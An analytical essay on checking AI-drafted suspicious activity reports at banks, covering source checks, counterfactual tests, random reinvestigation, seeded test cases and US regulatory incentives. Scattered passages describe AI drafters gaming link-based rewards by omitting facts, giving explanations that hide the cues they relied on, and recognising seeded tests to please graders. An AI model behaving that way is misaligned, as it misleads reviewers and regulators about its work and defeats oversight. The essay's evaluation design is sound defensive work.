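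The most serious gap in source checks is that they miss omissions. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared AI-written disaster reports based on social media posts with official reports from the same days. Across three disasters, 85% to 90% of the figures in the AI reports appeared in the posts, so a source check would have passed most of them. Yet the AI reports contained only 5% to 11% of the official figures, because the posts contained so few of them. When graders checked for 15 kinds of information, the AI reports on one cyclone still looked about as complete as the official ones. Similarly, a suspicious activity report that omits Marlow's second account could pass a source check and look complete.

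If a bank rewarded the drafter for the share of sentences with valid links, the drafter could raise its score by leaving out anything awkward to link, such as the fact that a search found no news of a flood. The bank could avoid this by counting its search logs as records that the drafter can link to.

### Changing the facts and running the case again

Counterfactual checks test whether a drafter's stated reasons drive its decision. If the drafter recommends closing Marlow's case because of the invoices, its recommendation should weaken when the bank removes them. If it flags structuring, the flag should weaken when the bank reduces the deposits from $9,000 to $4,000. Reordering the same transactions should not affect its conclusions.

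*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) adds such checks to a system that sorts alerts into dismiss, monitor and escalate groups. The system first retrieves the bank's policies, the customer's details, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then makes a recommendation, cites a record for each main claim, and lists evidence against the recommendation. Software rejects citations to records that do not exist and figures that do not match. Finally, the system makes small changes to the facts, or removes an important record, and runs the model again. If the model still cites or relies on a record that has been removed, Torres and colleagues call the citation "decorative".

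| Result | Language model alone | With retrieved records | With records and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious (precision) | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated (recall) | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations to records that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited record contains the names and figures mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
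| Alerts where a small, plausible change altered the decision | 28% | 41% | 58% |
| Appropriate response after losing a key record | 39% | 57% | 76% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from retrieving the records. The counterfactual checks added only a few points to accuracy but improved the match between reasons and decisions much more. Some of that improvement is expected, since the full system searches for changes that alter the decision and keeps those that do.

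The full system still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, although 98% of its citations were to real records. A simple rule that escalated alerts above a threshold missed slightly fewer, 22%, but raised far more false alarms. For every 1,000 suspicious alerts, the full system would escalate about 1,400 alerts in total and the rule about 4,300. The full system would therefore create much less work for reviewers, but the results also show that a system can explain its decisions well and still miss more suspicious alerts than a simple threshold does.

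The study has other limitations. The transactions were synthetic, and the researchers had to map the public data's two alert labels, suspicious and normal, onto their three groups. No experienced investigators reviewed the explanations. The measure of support is based on matching names and figures, so a sentence that reversed a record's meaning could pass. The system sorts alerts, an earlier and simpler job than writing a SAR.

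Counterfactual checks change a fact in the case and test whether the drafter's output changes. They can reveal that the drafter would have written the same report about anyone who wires money to Portugal, or that it closed a case for reasons unrelated to the invoices it cited. They miss errors when the drafter's stated reasons match its actual ones. For example, a drafter that relied on forged invoices and said so would pass.

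The check requires several extra model runs per alert. Torres and colleagues suggest limiting the full process to the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two changes for each. This is a sensible way to limit the extra runs, but the system may have confidently scored a wrongly closed case as low-risk, so the bank should also run the process on some low-risk alerts. A bank could also make the check too easy. Almost any drafter will change its recommendation if the bank deletes all 22 deposits, and a drafter trained to pass could learn to base each conclusion on one conspicuous record.

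### Showing the reviewer the records first

In a records-first review, the reviewer opens the ledger, the alert and the customer's file, then writes down a provisional decision and a one-line reason before the software reveals the draft. In principle, this can catch any of the three failures, because the reviewer judges the customer before reading the draft's persuasive account.

There is little evidence that answering first works. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, it did not reliably stop doctors from giving up a right answer for the AI system's wrong one. A related idea is to have two people search independently. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that studies disagree on whether this helps people find rare targets and that it may be too expensive for real workplaces.

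At 20 minutes of reading per case, applying the procedure to 20 drafts would take a bank reviewer nearly all of a seven-hour day. Applying it to a random two of the 20 would take 40 minutes. The reviewer would probably catch few extra errors, but the bank would learn how often reviewers abandon their own view for the drafter's. It could then have someone else reinvestigate those cases to see who was right.

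The check fails if the "records" given to the reviewer are a summary written by the same drafter. If that summary leaves out Marlow's invoices, it leads the reviewer to the drafter's conclusion before they see the draft. Reviewers under time pressure can also write "unclear, see draft" every time, which meets the software's requirement without giving a judgment of their own.

### Deciding before drafting

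Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measurable work from unmeasurable work suggests another safeguard. An investigator decides from the records whether to file and writes down the reasons, including the evidence against the decision. The AI then drafts a narrative or closure note from that decision. Reviewers' approval can then affect the prose without directly affecting the decision.

A bank has a further reason to ask for the decision separately from the explanation when the decision maker is a language model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on AI graders, summarises experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to answer questions and left those cues out of their explanations. A model that both decides and explains may therefore give reviewers a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds. With a separate decision, the bank can at least count how often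 the model is right, whatever its explanations look like.

None of these studies tested the arrangement on SARs, so it remains a proposal. Its obvious weakness is that a drafter told to "close" will write the best case for closing. The person who made the decision should therefore check the final text against the list of evidence on both sides. This adds little work at a bank where one person already investigates and another decides. The check won't achieve much if the decision maker sees only an AI-written summary or accepts every recommendation within seconds.

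### Reinvestigating a random sample

All the checks so far start from cases and records that the normal process has already selected. To find what that process missed, a bank can draw a random sample of finished cases, including closed alerts, and have someone reinvestigate each from the beginning without seeing the first decision, the draft or the closure note. A closed alert was a miss if the reinvestigator finds good reason to suspect the customer, and a filed report was probably weak if the reinvestigator finds none.

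If 1% of closed alerts are real misses and the bank samples 300 closed alerts, it has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one miss. Each sampled alert has a 0.99 chance of not being a miss, so the chance that the sample contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

When a sample includes an alert where wrongdoing was missed, the reinvestigator still has to recognise it. If 1% of sampled alerts are misses, a reinvestigator who recognises half of them will find one in only 0.5% of sampled alerts.

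| Misses that the reinvestigator recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | About 300 |
| Half | 78% | About 600 |
| One in five | 45% | About 1,500 |

The lower rows may be the realistic ones, because cases that fooled the first investigator are likely to fool a second one with the same records and training. An AI reinvestigator built on the same model as the drafter could also repeat the drafter's mistakes. A good reinvestigation of Marlow would therefore need new information, such as from a search for other accounts or a request to another bank.

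The bank may also be missing many cases even if a sample check finds none. If it closes 50,000 alerts a year and finds no misses in a sample of 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 500 missed cases a year. If the reinvestigator recognises only half of the misses, the total could be 1,000. If the bank finds three misses in the sample, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.9%. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to show which of two good drafters is better.

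At three hours per case, 300 reinvestigations take 900 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A large bank can spare that much staff time. A small bank that closes only 300 alerts a year would have to redo all of them, so it might do better to pool results with other banks that use the same drafter.

The best evidence that sampling can find missed crime comes from U.S. Bank's tests of what its alert caps missed. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank regularly had investigators examine a sample of alerts just below the cut-off, which nobody would otherwise have read. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a SAR. The bank later reviewed alerts it had suppressed, mostly from six-month periods, and filed 1,528 late SARs covering more than $318 million.

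A SAR is not proof of a crime, and the sample came from just below the cut-off, where suspicious cases are probably more common. A random sample of alerts that someone had already investigated and closed would have a far lower yield.

The simplest way to defeat the check is to stop doing it, as U.S. Bank did in April 2012. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, seems to have defeated it by not acting on the results. It investigated only groups of events with a risk score of 20 or more, although internal analyses indicated that some lower-scoring groups warranted reports, according to Board Stewardship's *SEC Fines Merrill Lynch USD 7.5 Million Over Suspicious Activity Reporting Lapses*. The brokerage left the flaw uncorrected for years and failed to file hundreds of reports, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

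Setting a target for the miss rate can make reinvestigation less reliable. If a manager's bonus depends on a low miss rate, the reinvestigators will feel pressure to agree with the first decision. Someone outside the unit should draw the sample, and the bank should decide in advance what it will do if the miss rate is high.

### What airports learned from seeded threats

To create a seeded case, a bank places a case with a known answer in the normal workload. Airports have used the same method for many years, with software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports them, and shows the screener the result at once. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback. Reviewers of closed alerts also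 get hardly any feedback from real cases.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests, so the inserted-image score does reflect some ability to catch real items. For each standard deviation increase in that score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by about 46%.

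Testing with inserted images also overstates how well screeners detect real items. They found 79% of the real items, but their hit rate on inserted images was higher and reached about 90% in the later years. Some inserted images look artificial, and screeners may have become familiar with others, since the airport replaced as few as 10% a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in the hit rate came from familiarity and how much from real improvement.

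As the scores bunched together near the top, it took more images to tell good screeners from poor ones. A moderately reliable comparison needed 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Banks would struggle to produce that many test cases, because a convincing fake launderer needs months of transactions, a plausible business and a customer file, whereas an X-ray image of a knife can go into any bag.

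Seeding might also make reviewers better at spotting crimes, but only the kinds that are seeded. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that contained a T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. When a new group looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the added trials. Reading a ledger is very different from searching for letters, but a bank that seeds mostly structuring cases should not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting false invoices.

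### Seeding cases at a bank

A bank could take an old case that ended in a conviction, change the names, dates and amounts, and load it into a realistic copy of its systems. The drafter and reviewer would handle the alert as usual, and software would block any report from reaching FinCEN. The result would show directly whether the process would have closed a real case. The bank also needs to seed innocent customers who look odd, such as a tiler who is suddenly busy after a flood, because otherwise a drafter that reports everybody would get a perfect score. Airport software has a similar gap, since the data Buser and colleagues used did not include false alarms.

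Suppose the process catches 30 of 40 seeded criminals. Its catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). A rival product that caught 33 might just have been lucky. Using four times as many cases, 160, with the same catch rate would cut the width of the interval by about half, to between 68% and 81%.

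The interval covers chance alone. It doesn't allow for a poor choice of cases, as an invented breakdown of the 40 shows.

| Kind of crime | Seeded cases | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Money mules | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| False invoices | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% |

If most of the bank's real launderers use false invoices, the process catches well under 75% of them. The bank could raise the overall figure to 85% by replacing six of the false-invoice cases with structuring cases, without catching any more criminals. The table also contains no information about laundering methods that nobody at the bank has thought of, whereas someone reinvestigating a random sample might find one.

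Testing the reviewers alone is much cheaper. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reports on cybersecurity alerts, did this with AI reviewers by planting defects in the reports. One altered report dismissed a possible attack, without detailed analysis, because the system routinely used that kind of communication. A bank could similarly plant a closure note that clears Marlow because tilers routinely buy tiles. This would test whether reviewers notice a missing argument, but not whether the drafter can find a launderer.

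### Known-answer tests of AI investigators

Researchers have begun to test AI investigators on cases with known answers. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the best of 14 AI models passed only 43% of the time on a new benchmark of money-laundering investigations. This single pass rate does not separate missed crimes from other mistakes.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured catching wrongdoing separately from satisfying reviewers. It gave an AI agent a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases and had the agent trace the rest of the money. On average, the agent using GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the transfers it should have found, and 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case.

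The averages don't show how much the agent missed in the largest cases. In the Bybit case, it submitted 2,085 transfers and 94% were correct, but the case contained 199,518. A reviewer who checked every submitted transfer against its source would have been very satisfied, even though the investigation missed 99% of the laundering. The agent had stopped before exploring most branches. In a smaller case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only one.

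Not every omission matters, since in another case 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues ran the agent only once on each case, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries, so a longer investigation might have found more. The cases were thefts on a public blockchain, where the agent could query the transfer records directly, whereas a bank sees only its own part of a chain of transfers.

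If an AI drafter can recognise seeded cases, it may pass them without getting better at detection. An invented customer may have a thinner history than a real one, which could make the case recognisable, and the experiments with o3 suggest that some models adjust their behaviour to match what a grader seems to want. The bank can also spoil the test by accident if it trains the drafter on the seeds or stores them in a memory of past cases, because the catch rate will then rise even if the drafter has learned only those cases. Rewarding high scores, as some airports do with their screeners, would add to the temptation to choose easy seeds.

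Seeds can also help correct for the main weakness of random reinvestigation, which is that reinvestigators miss some wrongdoing too. Suppose the bank hides 40 seeded misses among the closed alerts it sends to the reinvestigators, and they recognise 30, or 75%. If they also find three real misses in the random sample of 300, or 1%, the bank can divide 1% by 0.75 to estimate a true miss rate of about 1.3%. The sampling error is still large, and if the seeds are easier to recognise than real cases, as they were at the airport, the true rate is higher than the estimate.

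## What regulators reward, and proposals to change it

A bank that tests its AI drafter with seeded cases may catch more criminals, but it can expect little credit from US regulators for doing so. Existing rules set no standard for the effectiveness of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme (all its policies, controls, training and testing), according to FinCEN's (2026) summary of its plan to change the rules. Examiners mostly judge what they can see, such as whether a report is complete and on time.

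### What draws criticism

The table shows four ways the Marlow case could end, chosen to show where the examiner's view and the truth differ.

| What the bank did | Truth about Marlow | What the examiner finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a complete report on time | Innocent | A complete report | No criticism |
| Filed a complete report three weeks late | Guilty | A missed deadline | Criticism |
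| Closed the alert with a persuasive note | Guilty | A decision that looks reasonable | No criticism |
| Closed the alert with a careless note | Innocent | A poorly supported decision | Possible criticism |

Of the four cases, only the two in which the bank judged Marlow correctly might draw criticism. These examples are deliberately awkward, since careful work usually produces both good decisions and good paperwork. An examiner who happened to read Marlow's bank statements might also question the closure.

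A compliance manager who wants a clean examination will ask reviewers to check completeness, deadlines and backlogs. Reviewers then approve drafts that do well on those points, and their approvals shape what the AI drafter writes. This can happen even if everyone at the bank would rather catch criminals.

Long before AI drafted suspicious activity reports, banks' representatives admitted to defensive filing and blamed fear of examiners' criticism, according to 2010 congressional testimony quoted by Bloomberg Law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in bank supervision. He was arguing for lighter regulation, but his complaint matches what the banks' representatives said.

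### The October 2025 guidance

US authorities have tried to cut some of this paperwork. In *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), FinCEN and four banking agencies confirmed that closure notes are optional. They also said that banks need not separately review each customer they have reported to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Banks can rely on their ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed.

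The separate reviews began with FinCEN's suggestion in October 2000 that, as a rule of thumb, banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Over the years, people came to treat the suggestion as a requirement. Similarly, FinCEN encouraged banks to write closure notes in 2006 but never required it.

The guidance changes no legal requirement, so its effect depends on what examiners ask for. If they keep praising long closure notes, banks will keep writing them. AI drafting makes this more likely. The guidance aims to save staff time, which used to be a good reason to write less, but a bank that can produce a three-page note in seconds saves almost no time by writing less.

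### What the new programme rule would call effective

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform, a rewrite of the programme rules. Three banking agencies proposed matching rules at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as proposals. FinCEN intends to give banks 12 months to prepare after it issues a final rule, so the new standard is unlikely to apply before late 2027. FinCEN expanded the reform in November by proposing changes to the checks that banks make on their customers, as the bank regulator FDIC (2026) announced.

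Under the April proposal, a programme is effective if the bank meets two conditions:

1. It has established the programme properly, with controls based on its own risks, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer.
2. It carries out the programme "in all material respects".

In 2020, FinCEN asked for comments on a definition that also required an effective programme to provide information "with a high degree of usefulness to government authorities". The 2026 definition leaves this condition out, so a bank's programme could legally count as effective even if its reports had never helped anyone.

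FinCEN can reasonably defend its approach on the grounds that a bank does not control whether police read its reports, and it considers it impossible for any bank to detect every illicit transaction. It also warns against "paper programs" that appear to meet the requirements but do not detect crime. In one of its examples, a bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk. FinCEN would not consider that programme reasonably designed.

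When deciding whether to take action against a bank, FinCEN's director would still consider whether it had given law enforcement highly useful information, where its size and business made that possible. A bank with orderly procedures would therefore not need useful reports to pass, though they could help a bank already facing possible action.

The proposal also affects which checks a bank might choose. Under it, independent testing should use objective criteria, and auditors should not substitute their judgement for the bank's. Seeded cases fit this well because their answers are known in advance. An auditor who reinvestigated Marlow and disagreed with the closure would find it harder to get the bank to accept the finding. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that much will depend on how supervisors apply the rule.

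### Who answers for an AI-written report

FinCEN encourages banks to consider generative AI and says that responsible experiments will not, by themselves, raise their risk of major regulatory action. It also shares some of the industry's concern that general guidance on managing model risk is too burdensome for anti-money-laundering work. If regulators relax that guidance, banks will have one less reason to test their AI drafters thoroughly.

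The proposal would give banks some credit for effective use of AI, which is one of the innovative activities with "demonstrable outputs" that the director would consider. The easiest outputs to demonstrate are the numbers of alerts cleared and reports filed, which an AI drafter can raise without catching anyone. The catch rate on seeded test cases, some involving innocent customers, would be much better evidence. FinCEN asked for comments on how the director should weigh such activities, so the final rule could be more specific.

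Each bank would have to name a person in the United States responsible for establishing and running the programme and for monitoring compliance day to day. FinCEN expects this officer to have real authority, enough staff and suitable technology. If a bank let an AI agent close alerts without human review and the agent wrongly closed Marlow's, the officer could not shift responsibility to the software, although one mistaken closure would be unlikely to bring a penalty.

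This arrangement gives the officer a reason to ask how often the agent is wrong. But the officer would need much longer to answer that question than to tell an examiner whether every alert has a complete file.

### More reports and fewer reports

Regulators want fewer useless reports and more useful ones, but banks can easily interpret this as contradictory instructions about how many reports to file. AUSTRAC, for example, has warned banks against filing large numbers of low-quality computer-generated reports, and has also criticised wealth managers because 98% of them filed none in 2025.

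The 98% does not prove neglect, because a small financial planner might well go a year without seeing anything suspicious. AUSTRAC's 2024 compliance data is better evidence. In it, 92% of wealth management businesses claimed to have no high-risk customers, but the agency's own supervision suggested that many were exposed to stolen identities and other risks. Its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, reminded the businesses that they don't need proof of an offence to file a report.

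Thomas also said that a similar approach to non-bank lenders had led to an increase in reports. An increase is encouraging when a sector has been filing almost nothing, but it does not show that the new reports were good. In the Italian inspection study, the intelligence unit gave about half of the extra reports a high rating, which is some reason for hope.

The US signals are also mixed. In a statement published by FinCEN when the October 2025 guidance came out, Treasury official John Hurley promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The April proposal then warned banks not to automatically dismiss possible structuring as low-value, because it may be connected to drug trafficking or other crime. Marlow's bank would still have to judge whether the deposits are harmless or part of something serious, which it already found difficult.

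Penalties still push firms towards filing. In August 2026, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, its largest against a broker-dealer. Pressure to file may also come from abroad. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards, and two other international bodies have found US efforts against money laundering inadequate. If US regulators respond by demanding more reports, banks with AI drafters can supply them very cheaply.

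### Feedback from investigators

A 2013 Bloomberg Law article proposed that investigators record each time a SAR helps a criminal investigation. FinCEN would then calculate the share of useful reports for each institution and each type of crime. Banks would need only a reliable success rate, not a verdict on every report. According to GAO, a law passed in 2021 already requires FinCEN to give institutions more feedback as far as practicable. The IRS's CI-FIRST programme also offers some banks feedback on how IRS investigators use their reports.

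The main attraction is that the people best placed to learn the truth would judge the reports. Their judgements could also correct a circular argument that Bloomberg Law describes. A bank decides that a country is high-risk, looks harder at payments to it, and files more reports about it. The bank may then treat those reports as proof that the country was high-risk. An AI drafter that reuses past narratives could repeat this mistake thousands of times, for instance by describing all payments to Portugal as suspicious because past narratives described them that way. Low success rates for those reports would give the bank a reason to reconsider.

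According to the article, investigators would have little extra work because they would record only the reports they had already consulted. That now looks optimistic, since the Justice Department has had trouble tracing reports to outcomes.

A more basic problem is that success rates favour easy cases. Suppose a bank files 500 reports on cheque fraud and 500 on false invoices. Within a year, investigators find 100 of the cheque fraud reports useful and 10 of the false invoice reports.

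| What the bank reports | Reports | Useful within a year | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque fraud and false invoices | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| Cheque fraud only | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The bank could nearly double its success rate by no longer reporting false invoices, but investigators would lose ten useful reports. Calculating a separate rate for each type of crime, as the article proposed, would remove much of this incentive. Within each type, however, a bank could still report only its clearest cases. Investigators cannot give feedback on cases they never receive, so feedback is a poor way to find alerts that banks wrongly closed, though it works well for improving reports.

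### Examination by results

Examiners could go further and judge a bank by how much crime its reports help to uncover. Bloomberg Law argued that a bank that files thousands of useless reports might pass today's checks "with flying colors" and yet badly need improvement. An examination based on results would expose this and give banks a reason to buy AI systems that investigate well rather than ones that only produce polished reports.

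The results arrive too late for examiners to use. An examiner who visits in 2027 might be judging reports that lead to convictions in 2031, and by then the bank may have replaced its AI drafter several times. Many results also depend on luck and on how many investigators the police can spare. At the fiscal 2025 rate of about one new IRS-CI investigation for every 17,500 SARs, a bank that files 10,000 reports a year has a better than even chance of starting no investigations that year, even if its reports are good. Counting other agencies and reports that help existing cases would give larger numbers, but more than half of all institutions file fewer than ten reports a year, which is too few to judge by results.

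Examiners could instead use tests with known answers, since a bank can measure within weeks how many planted cases it catches. A regulator could write the cases and give the same ones to many banks, which would help small banks and stop banks from choosing easy cases. The regulator would have to replace the cases often, because software companies would soon train their products on any that leaked. A test would cover only the crimes the regulator had thought to include, so it would work best alongside investigators' feedback.

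### Lighter penalties for reasonable misses

The April proposal would already do part of this. If a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not for isolated or technical mistakes. The limit would not cover criminal cases, and banking agencies would have to consult FinCEN before taking major supervisory action.

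In Takáts's model, smaller expected fines reduce the benefit of filing weak reports, which is a good reason for such leniency. A bank that honestly believed the flood story could close Marlow's case without fearing that one mistake would ruin it. It could also ask its AI drafter to set out the evidence on both sides, because keeping an honest record of doubt would be less risky.

But leniency can also excuse neglect, especially if examiners judge what was reasonable from the bank's notes. An AI drafter can write a plausible explanation for every case the bank closes. It can also make the same mistake in hundreds of cases, where each instance looks like an isolated error.

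Suppose the drafter wrongly closed 500 (1%) of a bank's 50,000 closed alerts. An examiner who reads a random 50 has about a 61% chance of seeing none of the mistakes and a 31% chance of seeing just one. Even an examiner who recognised every mistake in the sample would therefore find at most one about nine times in ten, so a systemic failure would usually look like an isolated error or go unnoticed.

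FinCEN's proposal still treats some failures as serious, such as ignoring repeated warnings and using monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions. U.S. Bank, which capped its alerts and then stopped testing what it was missing, seems to fit both examples. But a bank that never ran such tests would have fewer warnings to ignore. Requiring independent testing helps only if the tests look for missed crimes.

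A regulator could deal with this by offering leniency only to banks that regularly run seeded cases, reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts, and fix what they find. A bank that discovered 500 wrongly closed cases and reported them late would then be better off than one that never looked. This seems the most promising form of leniency, though a bank could still choose tests it expected to pass.

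### A charge for poor reports

Takáts suggested a fee on every report. A regulator could instead charge banks only for poor reports, so that a bank with good judgement would pay less. Either charge would restore a reason to be selective about what they report, which banks lost when AI made drafting easy. Sending poor reports back for rewriting would no longer achieve this, because an AI drafter can rewrite them in seconds.

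The size of the charge matters a lot. The bank pays it whenever a customer it reported turns out to be innocent. The next table uses the same invented figures as the earlier fee example, in which a report costs $20, the fine is $100,000, and an unreported crime has a 50% chance of coming to light.

| Charge | Chance of crime at which filing becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| $100 | 0.24% |
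| $1,000 | 2% |
| $5,000 | 9.1% |

In that example, cases with a low signal had a 0.11% chance of being criminal, and cases with a high signal had an 8.3% chance. A charge of $100 or $1,000 would stop the bank from reporting low-signal cases but not high-signal ones. A charge of $5,000 would also stop it from reporting the high-signal cases, which include 90 of the 100 criminals. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to be sure of setting the charge at a safe level.

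Someone would also have to decide which reports were poor. Investigators seldom establish that a customer is innocent, so the charge might fall on reports that nobody had used, including accurate ones that nobody had read. If officials judged the text instead, banks would spend money on better writing. A charge would also give Australia's wealth managers another reason to file nothing. If a charge makes sense at all, it is only for institutions that already file many reports, and it would need to start low.

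### What a closure note should keep

Allowing shorter closure notes was sensible, because an AI drafter can write a long one without doing any extra checking. Banks had also complained of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file, as Hurley acknowledged in remarks quoted on the legal news site Mondaq.

Having no note causes a different problem. Suppose customs officers catch the Portuguese exporter in 2029 and Marlow's bank wants to know why it closed the alert three years earlier. The ledger still shows 22 deposits, but it does not show that the owner blamed a flood, or whether anyone looked for a second account. The bank can't tell whether the owner lied convincingly, the investigator skipped a step, or the AI drafter left something out, so it can't search for other cases it closed for the same bad reason.

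A useful note could be short: "Closed 18 July. Owner says a flood brought in new customers. No news of a flood found. Checked ledger, customer file and news. Did not check other accounts. Portuguese company register unavailable." This would fit FinCEN's advice that a short statement is usually enough. The bank could write more in a complicated case.

The bank's software should fill in the list of sources from its own log, so that the list cannot include searches the AI drafter never ran. The log would not prove that anyone understood the records, and a drafter trained on it might open files just to lengthen the list. But after learning the truth about Marlow, the bank could find every alert it had closed based on an unconfirmed explanation.
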